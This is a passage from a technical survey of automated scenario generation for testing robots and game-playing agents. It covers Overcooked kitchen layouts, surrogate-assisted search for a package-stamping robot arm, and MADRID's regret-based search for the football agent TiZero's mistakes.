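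Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues also searched the kitchen tiles directly, running MAP-Elites without the GAN and replacing 20 random tiles at each step. The resulting kitchens had empty rooms and lacked the partial symmetry of human designs.

### Repairing a kitchen with the fewest edits

A GAN learns what kitchens look like but not what makes them usable, so it may leave out the pot or wall off the serving counter. In the Mario study, the objective steered the search towards playable scenes. Nikolaidis argues against doing this in general because the search spends many simulations on invalid scenes and the tester can't use the objective for something else, such as the team's performance. The alternative is to let the search generate any scene and repair it before simulating it.

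Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020), in *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, developed the repair method for dungeons in the style of *The Legend of Zelda*. A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem in which all formulas are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each combination of a tile and an object type has a variable that is 1 if the object is on that tile and 0 if not. For the kitchens, the solution had to meet these conditions:

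- Every tile has exactly one type, and no floor tile lies on the outer border.
- There is one robot and one person.
- There are one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving counters, and at most six of these in total.
- The person can reach the robot, every floor tile and all the equipment.

The last condition is the hardest to write as linear formulas. The program treats it as a flow problem in which units of flow start at the person's tile and travel between neighbouring tiles, and each tile the person must reach absorbs one unit. Flow can enter a pot or other equipment but can't leave it, and it can't pass through a counter. The equations have a solution only if an open path leads to each target.

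Among all valid kitchens, the program picks the one with the lowest edit score. Moving an object by one tile counts for 1 point and deleting it counts for 20. Adding an object counts for 0, because something else has to disappear to make room for it.

In the following made-up kitchen, P is a pot, O an onion dispenser, D a dish dispenser, S a serving counter, # an ordinary counter, H the person and R the robot. Dots are floor.

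```
Generated        Repaired

P # O # #        # P O # #
D H . R #        D H . R #
# . . . S        # . . . S
# # P # #        # # P # #
```

The pot in the top left corner is invalid because nobody can stand next to it. Replacing it with a counter would change only one tile, but the penalty for deleting a pot is 20. Swapping it with the counter on its right changes two tiles, but the penalty is only 2 because each object moves one step. The pot can't be swapped with the dish dispenser below it, since the dispenser would then be out of reach. The program therefore swaps the pot with the counter, which keeps both pots. Keeping both matters for a study of cooperation because two pots let the cooks work separately, whereas they would have to take turns if there were only one.

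In the *Zelda* experiment, 24.3% of the GAN's levels were playable before repair and all were playable afterwards. The share that were both playable and unique rose from 12.9% to 85.1%, and a repair took 0.13 seconds on average. Repairing random tiles also gives playable levels, but they keep less of the human designers' style. Designers tend to put the key far from the door, with an average shortest path of 12.5 steps, compared with 8.6 in repaired GAN levels and 7.8 in repaired random ones.

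The flow conditions guarantee that a route to the pot exists, but they don't treat the cooks as obstacles, so one cook may still block the other's route.

### The planners, the objective and the measures

Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues tested two ways of controlling the robot. In centralised planning, one program computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks before they start, so they never have to guess each other's intentions. In human-aware planning, the robot uses the person's movements to infer which subtask they are pursuing, such as fetching an onion. It then chooses its own subtask by expected cost, using a method called QMDP that makes the same simplification as hindsight optimisation in the joystick arm.

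The simulated person followed fixed rules, always choosing the most urgent subtask without considering the robot. When the two cooks blocked each other, both moved randomly until they were free. Because of this randomness, the researchers simulated each kitchen 50 times and used the median. With the mean, the work would have appeared evenly shared in a kitchen where one cook did everything in half the runs and nothing in the other half.

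The team's performance was a single number:

10,000 × orders delivered + 100 × steps left after the second order + steps left after the first

If the team delivers its soups at steps 20 and 60, it scores 20,000 + 4,000 + 80 = 24,080. The researchers then rescaled the score to lie between 0 and 1.

The experiments measured workload split and team fluency. Workload split consists of three differences, each calculated by subtracting the person's count from the robot's, for onions handled, dishes handled and orders delivered. Team fluency, meaning how well the cooks' actions mesh, is measured by the percentage of time both cooks are active and the number of steps in which they are stuck. The four experiments combined these measures as follows.

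| Robot's planner | What the search maximised | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Team performance | Workload split |
| Human-aware | Team performance | Workload split |
| Human-aware | Shortfall against a robot that knows the person's subtask | Workload split |
| Human-aware | Team performance | Team fluency |

Only the third experiment looked for failures. Its objective was regret, the difference between another policy's result and that of the system under test in the same scenario. It used regret rather than poor performance alone because any team is slow if the onions are far from the pot. Here, regret isolated the losses that came from having to infer what the person was doing.

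Each search evaluated 10,000 kitchens and took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors. In the fluency experiment, CMA-ME filled 624 cells, compared with 563 for random inputs to the same GAN and repair program. The advantage was smaller than in the Mario study but statistically significant over five runs of each method (p = 0.013). The additional kitchens included some with narrow dead-end corridors.

### Corridors, blocked pots and a wrong guess

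Some kitchens generated under centralised planning had the onions, dishes, pot and serving counter all in one narrow corridor. The cook who started inside did all the work, which was optimal because a second cook would only have been in the way. In kitchens where the equipment was close together and both cooks could reach it, they shared the work evenly.

The human-aware robot produced similar splits of the work without a common plan. In one kitchen the equipment stood in a row, and whichever cook reached the leftmost onion dispenser first blocked the other and completed both orders alone. In others, each cook started near their own pot, so they hardly needed to coordinate and divided the work evenly and quickly.

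The search for failures found two kitchens in which the team got stuck for different reasons. In one, the simulated person picked up an onion just as the robot put the third onion into the pot. No pot had room for another onion, so the person walked to the full pot and waited in the robot's way. This happened because the rules for the simulated person didn't cover this case.

In the other kitchen, the cooks met in a narrow corridor in front of an onion dispenser. The person needed a dish, but stepped back towards the onions in one of the random moves meant to free the two cooks. The robot inferred from this step that the person wanted an onion, so it didn't back out to let them pass. The robot was at fault here because it treated every movement as deliberate.

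### The study with human participants

A kitchen's position on the map depended on the simulated person, so Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues tested how much it changed when they replaced some of that person's actions with random ones. With 10% random actions, the rank correlation between old and new positions was 0.67 for simultaneous activity and 0.76 for time stuck. In the two workload archives, it was about 0.7 for onions but only 0.39 and 0.50 for orders. The correlation was higher for onions because in the most uneven kitchens one cook reliably blocked the dispenser.

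The researchers then recruited 27 people aged 20 to 30 to cook with the human-aware robot online, using a keyboard, while an experimenter watched by video call. After three practice rounds, every participant played in the same 12 kitchens in random order. The simulations had predicted an even workload in three kitchens, an uneven workload in three, high fluency in three and low fluency in three. The researchers averaged each participant's results across the three kitchens of each type, then compared opposite types with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the within-person differences.

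| Measure | Kitchens compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in onions handled | Uneven and even workload | Larger in uneven (z = 3.97, p < 0.001) |
| Difference in orders delivered | Uneven and even workload | Larger in uneven (z = 2.57, p = 0.01) |
| Difference in dishes handled | Uneven and even workload | Not significant |
| Simultaneous activity | High and low fluency | Higher in high fluency (z = 4.54, p < 0.001) |
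| Time stuck | High and low fluency | Not significant |

The time spent stuck didn't differ, because people noticed blockages and stepped aside, which the simulated person never did on purpose. Most participants said long, narrow paths made a kitchen hard, especially when there was no way around them. One praised the robot for standing aside in a narrow passage, while others complained that it sometimes blocked them.

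Simultaneous activity may not capture what people experience as fluent teamwork. Guy Hoffman, who proposed the measure, found in an earlier study that it did not correlate significantly with viewers' ratings of a simulated team. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot arm in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (2023). Viewers agreed more strongly that the team "worked fluently together" when both partners were active for more of the time, but their answers to seven other statements, such as whether the robot was trustworthy, hardly changed. The kitchen study therefore gives good evidence that layouts change how people and robots move, but weaker evidence about how the cooperation feels.

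### Is it the robot or the kitchen?

The robot ran the same program in all 12 kitchens, and every participant played in all of them, so neither the program nor differences between people can explain why the split of work changed. Someone who had watched only the corridor kitchens might have concluded that the robot takes over the work or leaves it all to its partner, but it would have seemed cooperative in a kitchen with two accessible pots.

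The behaviour still depends on the robot's program, and a robot that backed out of corridors would have produced different numbers in the same kitchens. To measure a planner's effect, a tester has to keep the kitchen fixed and change the planner, as the search for failures did with its fully informed robot. The 12 kitchens came from opposite ends of the maps, so the study shows how much a layout can matter, but not how much it matters in a typical kitchen.

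### Fixed kitchens in 2025 and 2026

Fixed layouts are still the norm. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that more than 700 papers use Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and almost all of them vary only the partners. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, uses the five standard kitchens. Three of the five barely test adaptation to a partner. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) paired up a varied population of cooks and found distinct styles of play only in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit kitchens.

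The standard kitchens also make it hard to tell whether a team fails because its members have incompatible habits or because they face unfamiliar situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents separately, each with a copy of itself as its partner. In Counter Circuit, the agents scored 163 on average with their copies but only 59 with each other. The researchers then trained agents from starting positions taken from games between mismatched pairs, though each agent still practised only with its own copy. The average scores rose to 184 with copies and 140 with each other, so most of the failures had come from unfamiliar situations.

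OvercookedV2, their new version of the benchmark, limits how far the cooks can see and shows the recipe to only one of them, so they have to communicate. The same remedy no longer works. In one kitchen, agents trained that way scored 137 when paired with copies of themselves and −12 when paired with each other. Scores can be negative because wrong dishes lose points. The new kitchens are again a small handmade set, with three types in two versions each, so the benchmark makes communication harder but doesn't test many layouts.

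In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and tested agents on 100 new ones. Agents from two leading methods, each trained in one kitchen to cope with varied partners, scored zero in all 100. They had learned movements such as going to the third tile from the left, rather than the steps of making soup. An agent trained across many kitchens, with only a copy of itself as a partner, could cook in the new ones. It also collided less often with human partners in two of the standard kitchens, neither of which it had seen before.

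Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than Jha and colleagues' agent and agents from four methods that train in a single kitchen. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that also combines new partners with new kitchens.

A random set of test kitchens can still miss rare layouts such as the dead-end corridors that CMA-ME found.

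## A robot and a person working at the same table

A joystick scenario lasts a few seconds, so a search can simulate thousands of them. Tasks with several steps take much longer. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, from the same laboratory, tests a robot arm that stamps packages while a person labels them. Simulating one scenario takes a couple of minutes, so simulating 10,000 in a row would take about two weeks. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict how a scenario would turn out, and ran most of the search on its predictions.

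### The stamping robot

Three packages lie on an L-shaped table within reach of the arm and the person. Each package needs a label and a stamp, and the two can't work on the same package at once. Each label belongs to a particular package, so picking up a label commits the person to that package. The arm uses the same stamp for every package and can switch to another package on the way. The task ends when all three packages are finished, or after 100 seconds.

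The arm's policy applies hindsight optimisation, the method behind the joystick arm, to teamwork. It tracks the person's hand, updates the probability that they are heading for each package, and moves towards a package they probably don't want. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues tested this policy in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) with 28 people who tied bows around four boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot's hand never came within 8 centimetres of a participant's hand, which was the threshold for a collision. A robot that committed to a box as soon as it was 50% confident of the person's goal was within that distance 0.44% of the time, but it finished sooner, in 60.6 seconds on average compared with 65.9. The four boxes always stood in a row, so the experiment didn't test the policy with other arrangements.

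### Searching a network's predictions

Surrogate models, which stand in for a simulator, had already sped up quality-diversity search in design and games. *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2018) combined MAP-Elites with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that suits problems with few, continuous parameters. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, used a deep neural network instead, because a deck is a choice among 180 cards and they needed 200 simulated games to judge each one. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, extended the approach to mazes and game levels under the name DSAGE. It works as follows:

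1. Simulate some random scenarios and train the network on the results.
2. Start an empty surrogate archive and fill it with an ordinary quality-diversity algorithm, using the network's predictions for the objective and the measures.
3. Select some of the elites, spread evenly across the surrogate archive.
4. Simulate the selected scenarios. Enter each one in a second archive, the ground-truth archive, according to its actual objective and measures.
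5. Add the results to the training data, retrain the network and return to step 2.

The loop stops after a set number of simulations and outputs the ground-truth archive. This archive contains only simulated results, so a wrong prediction can waste a simulation but can't add a false failure to the archive.

In DSAGE, step 2 made about 1.5 million predictions in 90 seconds, while simulating one *Super Mario Bros* level took 53 seconds on average. The surrogate archive starts empty in every round because the network has changed since the last one. Nikolaidis reports that successive surrogate archives tend to fill different cells of the ground-truth archive, so that together they cover it densely.

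### Why wrong predictions make good training data

At first the network is trained only on random scenarios, so it predicts poorly for unusual ones. Because the search looks for the highest predicted score, it collects scenarios for which the network predicts too high a score.

Suppose the network predicts 90 seconds for an arrangement of packages that really takes 40. The search stores the arrangement as a severe failure, the simulation in step 4 gives the true time, and retraining lowers the prediction for this arrangement and similar ones. The next round of search then no longer overrates them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network trained only once, on data collected beforehand, can't correct its errors this way. The search would keep returning the same overrated solutions because their true scores would never enter the training data.

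The loop is worse at correcting the opposite error, because if the network underrates a real failure, the search is unlikely to propose it. Selecting elites from all parts of the surrogate archive, including those with low predicted scores, partly reduces this risk.

Bhatt and colleagues measured how much the repeated correction matters. In the maze experiment, simulating every elite in the surrogate archive used up the budget in six or seven rounds. Simulating one elite from each block of 48 cells allowed about 220 rounds and raised the QD-score from 14,568 to 16,447. More rounds also mean more training, so they gave the version with few rounds as much total training as the version with about 220. It reached only 14,936, which suggests that most of the gain came from correcting errors.

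The network's predictions remained imprecise. At the end of a maze run, only 0.06% of the scenarios in the surrogate archive belonged in the cell the network had predicted, and the average error was 54 cells. Yet 97% of the selected scenarios landed in cells of their own. To make progress, the search needs scenarios that actually differ from one another, even if not in the ways the network predicted.

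DSAGE needed about 34,000 simulations to match the QD-score that MAP-Elites reached with 100,000. But a surrogate model doesn't always help. On the Mario levels, a basic version of DSAGE that simulated every elite and predicted the results directly from the level did significantly worse than CMA-ME without a surrogate.

### What the maze and Mario archives showed

The maze agent was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on mazes generated to suit its progress. It saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Bhatt and colleagues chose it because it always reached the goal in three mazes designed by people. Their objective depended only on whether a maze could be solved, and the measures were the number of wall squares and the length of the agent's path.

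The number of walls was a poor guide to difficulty. In one maze with very few walls, the agent got stuck in the top half until time ran out, yet it reached the goal in another maze that was cluttered and full of dead ends. When the researchers used repeated visits to the same square as a measure, they found mazes in which the agent looped right next to the goal. In one maze, the agent saw the goal several times but never found its way around the wall in front of it.

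The *Mario* tests used a planning program that had won two competitions in 2009. When the search used the number of jumps as a measure, it produced levels that ended in a "staircase trap", where the program had to jump repeatedly to get out. In a run that counted defeated enemies, one level ended with a cannon, and the program reached a high count by repeatedly jumping on its bullets.

### From game levels to a shared table

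A package scenario has six parameters, two coordinates for each of the three packages. The simulated person follows a nearly optimal path around obstacles to each package in turn. The researchers changed three parts of the DSAGE loop for this task.

The first change was to have the network predict two occupancy grids for the shared table, one for the arm and one for the person. An occupancy grid is a map of how often an agent will visit each square. In DSAGE, the network predicted one grid and then used it to predict the objective and the measures, which reduced the average error in the maze agent's predicted path length from 152 steps to 97.

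The researchers also adapted the repair step. Many sets of six coordinates put a package off the table or inside another package. A mixed-integer program, like the one for the kitchens, moves the packages as little as possible to make them fit. But a package 5 centimetres beyond the edge and one 50 centimetres beyond it can end up in the same place, so nothing steers the search back toward the table. The researchers therefore subtracted from the objective a penalty for how far the repair moved the packages.

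The search needs this penalty when a network predicts the scores. The network returns a prediction even for impossible coordinates, so the search can drift towards extreme values where the predicted completion time is absurdly high. Without the penalty, numerical errors stopped every run that used a surrogate. MAP-Elites did about equally well with and without the penalty.

The third change was to use gradients. A simulator reports how long a scenario took, but not how the time would change if a package moved slightly to the left. A neural network can supply this information, because its output is a differentiable function of its inputs. The gradient ∇f contains the rate at which the predicted objective changes with each parameter, and ∇m₁ and ∇m₂ contain the same for the two measures. The search generates a new scenario θ′ from the current one, θ, by

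θ′ = θ + c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + c₂∇m₂

A large positive c₀ moves the search towards longer completion times, and a large positive c₁ moves it towards higher values of the first measure. CMA-ES samples the three coefficients and adapts them towards the values that improve the archive most. It adjusts only these three numbers, however many parameters the scenario has.

The version with gradients is called DSAS, for differentiable surrogate assisted scenario generation. The version without them, SAS, runs CMA-MAE on the network's predictions.

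### Three archives, five algorithms

The researchers compared DSAS and SAS with three methods that used no network, CMA-MAE, MAP-Elites and random search. Each run was limited to 10,000 simulations, and the objective was always completion time. One archive, from the joystick task with two bottles, again used distance and input variation as measures. The other two came from the package task. One used the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong goal. The other used the length of the arm's path and the total time that either partner spent waiting for a package to become free.

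The table gives the average QD-scores, which are comparable only within a column.

| Algorithm | Joystick: distance and input variation | Packages: distance and wrong-goal probability | Packages: path length and waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| SAS | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

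In the first two archives, both surrogate methods did significantly better than the other three algorithms. In the archive of path lengths and waiting times, neither differed significantly from MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites filled more of the cells with short waits, because it makes small shifts in the packages' positions, and these are enough to vary the length of the arm's path when all the packages are in one part of the table. The surrogate methods found more scenarios, and slower ones, in the rest of the archive. Long waits are harder to preserve, because a small shift can make the person's goal obvious and send the arm elsewhere.

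Gradients did not help consistently. DSAS was better than SAS on the joystick task, worse in the first package archive and not significantly different in the second. The researchers suspect that gradients help when there are more parameters, since the joystick task has nine and the package task has six.

In the joystick experiment, DSAS and SAS found failures with a nearly perfect user and bottles far apart, a region where the earlier MAP-Elites map of the same arm showed none. An area may therefore look safe on such a map only because the search explored it poorly.

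Running fewer simulations didn't always save time. When scenarios lasted a couple of minutes, the surrogate methods reached a given score sooner. In the joystick task, where a simulation takes seconds, training and querying the network took more time than it saved.

The advantage also shrank when the search could change the person's behaviour. In an additional experiment on the first package archive, two more parameters controlled the person's speed and how directly they moved. SAS scored 120,790, CMA-MAE 120,687 and DSAS 106,573. The researchers attribute this to the new parameters altering the person's path much more than the package positions do, which makes the outcome harder to predict. If so, surrogates may help least in tests where human behaviour varies widely.

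*DreamTest* (2026) applies a related idea to reinforcement-learning agents. Its surrogate is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. The evaluation allows every method the same number of simulator runs and counts both new failures and distinct failure behaviours, so a method gains little from finding slight variations of one failure.

### The arm that reached for the person's package

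In one scenario from the DSAS archive, the person has just labelled package 1 and the arm has stamped package 3. The person and the arm now both head for package 2.

The cause is how the policy turns probabilities into motion. For each package the person might be heading for, the policy lists the packages the arm could stamp meanwhile and picks the nearest. In this scenario the arm still has to stamp packages 1 and 2, and package 2 is closer. The probabilities below are made up.

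| Person's possible goal | Probability | Packages open to the arm | Arm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Package 2 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Package 3 | 0.35 | 1 and 2 | 2 |

The policy then adds up the probabilities that lead to the same choice. Package 2 gets a weight of 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.60 and package 1 gets 0.40. The arm's motion is the weighted average of the straight paths to the two packages, so it moves mainly towards package 2, even though that is the person's most likely goal. By the time the robot has correctly inferred the person's goal from their movement, the arm has to travel all the way back to package 1, which causes a long delay.

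The error arises partly because the robot still treats package 1 as a possible goal, even though the person has already labelled it. With these numbers, ruling it out would raise the probability of package 2 to 0.40/0.75 = 0.53, and the arm would correctly go to package 1. A designer who checked only the robot's best guess of the person's goal would miss this fault, because that guess is correct.

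### Delays without a wrong guess

The joystick study had already shown that a wrong inference can stop a robot arm. The researchers also wanted to find slow scenarios with other causes, so they made inference error a measure. They defined it as the highest probability that the robot assigned, at any moment in the scenario, to a package other than the person's real goal. With three packages and no evidence, each has a probability of about one third, so a value near one third means that the robot never strongly favoured a wrong package, while a value near 1 means that it was almost certain of one at some point.

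The search keeps the slowest scenario at every level of this measure, so the low end of the archive contains delays that a wrong inference can't explain. In one of these scenarios, the maximum was only 0.3. The arm had to move from one part of the table to another, and the straight path brought it close to its joint limits or to hitting itself. It had to stop, replan and move to a different posture before continuing. The designer would have to change how the arm plans its path or move the packages, because a better model of the person would not help.

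A high value is less informative, because a wrong inference doesn't always cause a delay. In one scenario the robot gave a wrong package a probability of 0.9 while the person was on the way to package 2. The arm slowed but continued to package 3, where it had to go anyway, and the total time of 77 seconds was about average for the archive. A search for fast scenarios found one that took only 31 seconds despite a wrong-goal probability of 0.8, because the packages were so close together that the arm could quickly switch between them.

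Another slow scenario came from the archive with waiting time as a measure. The person labelled package 1 and then 2, while the arm stamped package 2 and then 1. The two worked smoothly until both needed package 3, so one had to wait. The policy chooses the nearest available package each time and doesn't plan the order of the whole task.

Such timing problems also affect newer robots. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work with people, reports that when robots handle an object together with a person, they often attempt the right manipulation but fail because they react too early or too late.

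### Real failures and errors in the simulator

The researchers re-enacted four of the generated scenarios with a real arm. A person copied the simulated person's movements while a depth camera tracked their hand. The failures occurred on the real arm too, but as in the joystick study, this doesn't show how often people would move that way on their own. The researchers decided against a study with free interaction because the failures are so rare that it would need a very large number of participants, and because the arm's unexpected movements could endanger them.

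Some of the failures found during development came from the simulation. In several scenarios, the simulated arm couldn't reach a package that the real arm could reach, because the file that describes the robot's links and joints contained small errors. The researchers then corrected them. A search for failures is good at finding such errors because it favours scenarios with high scores. If the simulated arm can't reach a package, the task runs until the time limit and gets the highest possible score. This helps in debugging a simulator, but testers have to check a generated failure before they attribute it to the robot's policy.

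A simulator can also miss real failures, and a surrogate trained only on its results will miss them too. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) addresses this by testing a simulated proxy together with the target system. In a robot manipulation experiment with a budget of 70 samples, the method found a task in which the target system failed but the proxy succeeded.

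## A football-playing AI that shoots at its own goal

The robot arms failed because of rules that people had written, so researchers could find the cause by reading the program. TiZero, which plays a football video game, is a neural network that learned by playing against copies of itself, and it has no such rules. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used their method, MADRID, to search for positions in which TiZero plays worse than weaker programs.

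### The game and the player

Google Research Football simulates a match between two teams of eleven, with three-dimensional physics and the usual rules, including offside. A match lasts five minutes, or 3,000 time steps. At each step every outfield player takes one of 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, sprinting, passing or shooting. The game controls the goalkeepers. The simulation is partly random, so the same shot from the same place can score or miss.

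Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained *TiZero*, a single network that controls all ten outfield players, each acting on its own observations. An untrained team almost never scores, so it gets little feedback from full matches. Training therefore began with the players and ball close to the opponent's goal and moved through ten levels of difficulty. TiZero then played against a growing pool of its earlier versions, most often those it had trouble beating. Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards.

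In a comparison with six other football programs, TiZero won 85% of its matches, drew 8.5% and lost 6.5%. It made about 19 passes per match, compared with 7 for the strongest earlier program.

### Regret against a weaker policy

Like the kitchen study's search for failures, MADRID maximises regret instead of poor results alone, so it passes over lost causes such as an opponent with the ball in front of an empty goal. For a starting position θ, regret is

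regret(θ) = V(π\*, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

where π_T is TiZero and π\* is the best possible policy. V(A, B) is the average result for team A when it plays team B from that position. The result is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if neither does, and play stops at the first goal.

Nobody knows the best policy for football, so Samvelyan and colleagues replaced it with a reference policy, π_R:

estimated regret(θ) = V(π_R, π_T) − V(π_T, π_T)

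The best policy does at least as well as any reference, so apart from chance this estimate can be too low but not too high. Both matches have the same starting positions and the same opponent, TiZero, and only the other team's policy changes. If the reference gets a better result, a better result was possible from that position, even if the reference isn't a good player in general.

The following made-up positions show how the scores arise.

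| Starting position | TiZero against TiZero | Reference against TiZero | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent has the ball in front of an empty goal | concedes: −1 | concedes: −1 | 0 |
| A teammate near the opponent's goal is offside | passes to the teammate, free kick: 0 | keeps the ball and scores: 1 | 1 |
| The ball is near the team's own goal | own goal: −1 | clears the ball: 0 | 1 |
| The ball is near the team's own goal, with space ahead | own goal: −1 | counterattacks and scores: 1 | 2 |

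A regret of 1 can therefore mean that the team missed a chance or conceded a needless goal, and a tester has to watch the replays to find out which. When the reference scores and TiZero doesn't, TiZero may have attacked badly in one match or defended badly in the other.

Samvelyan and colleagues averaged regret over four repetitions because of the randomness in the game. The highest regret they point out in one archive is 1.75. The maximum per repetition is 2, so the four repetitions totaled 7 out of a possible 8. Seven of the eight short matches therefore went as in the last row of the table, and the other ended without a goal.

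Even with four repetitions, the estimated regret can be high by chance. Suppose that both policies score from a certain position half the time and that otherwise nobody scores. The true regret is zero, but the estimate will be 0.5 or more in 37 of 256 cases, about one in seven. It will reach 1 in only one of the 256. A search that keeps the highest estimates will store some positions like this, so a tester should run the elites again before relying on their scores.

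### Searching 160 parts of the pitch

A scenario consists of 42 numbers, the two coordinates of each of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The measures are the ball's coordinates, and the pitch is divided into 160 cells. The archive's third dimension is the reference policy. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies: 48 checkpoints, which are copies of TiZero saved during its training, and the game's three scripted bots (easy, medium and hard). The archive therefore had 8,160 cells.

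Each scenario lasted at most 128 steps, or about 13 seconds of a five-minute match. Each search ran CMA-ME for 5,000 iterations and took about eight and a half days on one graphics card. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), presents MADRID as a way to diagnose a finished agent, and uses regret in a separate method to choose practice situations for agents that are still learning.

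Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The random baseline drew new positions and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero usually did better than the reference policies from random positions. The targeted baseline also drew every position from scratch but stored the best ones in an archive. It kept up with MADRID at first, then fell behind because it could not use the positions it had already found to generate better ones.

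In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other matches ended without a goal. MADRID selected these positions for high regret, and the random baseline suggests that TiZero is still the stronger player overall.

MADRID found high regret all over the pitch, and the highest values were mostly near the goal that the reference team was attacking. The time limit probably contributes to this, because a team that starts far from the goal has little chance of scoring in 13 seconds. Regret was also higher when the reference policy was a later checkpoint, and the scripted bots revealed about as much regret as checkpoints from the middle of training. A cell with low regret may therefore mean that the reference policy was too weak to show what TiZero was doing wrong.

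### Eleven kinds of mistake

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-scoring positions and described eleven kinds of mistake.

| Situation | What TiZero did | What the reference policy did |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate is clearly offside | passed to the teammate and gave away a free kick | kept the ball, ran towards the goal and scored |
| Own goal | shot into its own goal without being forced to | counterattacked from the same position, often scoring |
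| An opponent dribbles slowly | three defenders tried to block the opponent instead of tackling | walked past them and scored |
| A chance from a narrow angle | shot, and the goalkeeper blocked it | moved to a better angle first and scored |
| A teammate is better placed | kept the ball and shot, and the goalkeeper blocked it | passed to the teammate, who scored |
| A shot while running | sprinted while shooting, and the goalkeeper blocked it | stopped sprinting before the shot and scored |
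| Aimless running | ran back and forth with the ball | attacked the goal |
| Defending against a striker | took a path that left room for a shot | closed the striker down |
| The ball is near the opponent's goal | the whole team ran back, leaving one attacker alone | the attacker found a better position and scored |
| A clear chance | hesitated until an opponent took the ball | shot at once and scored |
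| A loose ball near the goalkeeper | the attacker turned back | reached the ball first and scored |

The list doesn't show how common each mistake is, although the scripted bots most often exploited hesitation before a shot. Two of the mistakes share a cause, which is that TiZero's players sprint all the time. This makes it harder for them to stop a slow dribbler and to shoot accurately.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe TiZero as reluctant to pass to better-placed teammates, unlike the scripted bots, which do so consistently. This is surprising because TiZero averaged 19.2 passes in Lin and colleagues' full matches, compared with 11.5 for the hard bot. The problem must be more specific than too little passing, such as which passes TiZero chooses close to the goal.

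### Does TiZero understand the offside rule?

Samvelyan and colleagues observed in replays that TiZero often passes to offside teammates. They conclude that it lacks "a deep understanding of the rules of the game", but this is an interpretation, and there is some evidence against it.

TiZero's input includes a flag for each player showing whether they are offside, so it doesn't have to work this out. Lin and colleagues also trained it with the offside rule switched on. Their screenshots show its defenders moving up in a line to catch an opponent offside, and a forward timing a run to stay onside. These scenes are hand-picked too, and a line of defenders might form for other reasons. But the scenes and the flags together make it unlikely that TiZero learned nothing about the rule.

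The behaviour of the reference policies doesn't settle the question either, because a policy that runs straight at the goal avoids an offside pass even if it ignores the rule, and the search favours whichever policy happens to do well from a position. A more direct test would change only the offside flag and measure whether TiZero's probability of passing changes. If the probability stays the same, the network is ignoring the flag in that position. If it changes, the network uses the flag but gives more weight to something else.

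No one has yet explained the own goals. Samvelyan and colleagues write that the reference policies don't get "tricked" in some of these positions, but nobody needs to deceive TiZero in the own-goal scenarios, since the search only placed the players and the ball. The researchers attribute TiZero's weaknesses in general to overfitting, meaning it adapted too closely to the situations and opponents it met in training. That could explain its weakness against slow dribblers if most of its training opponents sprinted as much as it does. But those opponents were earlier versions of TiZero, as were 48 of the 51 reference policies, so it may have trained against some of the policies that later beat it.

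A tester could move one player at a time and record when the own goal no longer happens. This would at least show what triggers it, though the tester can't check an explanation by removing a line of code, as was possible with the joystick arm.

### Could these positions occur in a real match?

MADRID can put any outfield player almost anywhere on the pitch. In a match, the positions result from both teams' earlier play, and TiZero controls half of the players. If its defenders would never leave a certain gap, a failure that depends on that gap is weak evidence of how TiZero plays in matches. TiZero also has a memory of earlier play, which is empty when a scenario begins in the middle of an attack.

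Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, raise the same objection to an attack that adds two stones to the board to make a Go program play badly. They call the resulting input unrealistic because the record of moves then implies that the program chose a poor move on the previous turn.

Regret removes positions from which no policy could do better, but it can keep playable positions that would never arise in a match. How much this matters depends on the mistake. Constant sprinting and shots from narrow angles don't seem to require a strange arrangement of players, so they probably also happen in normal matches, where a tester could count them. The own goals and the whole team running the wrong way may depend much more on the artificial start.

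A tester could begin the search with positions recorded in real matches and use each position's distance from the nearest recorded one as a measure. The archive would then show how far each failure is from normal play. Positions far from normal play would still interest anyone planning to use an agent in unfamiliar conditions.

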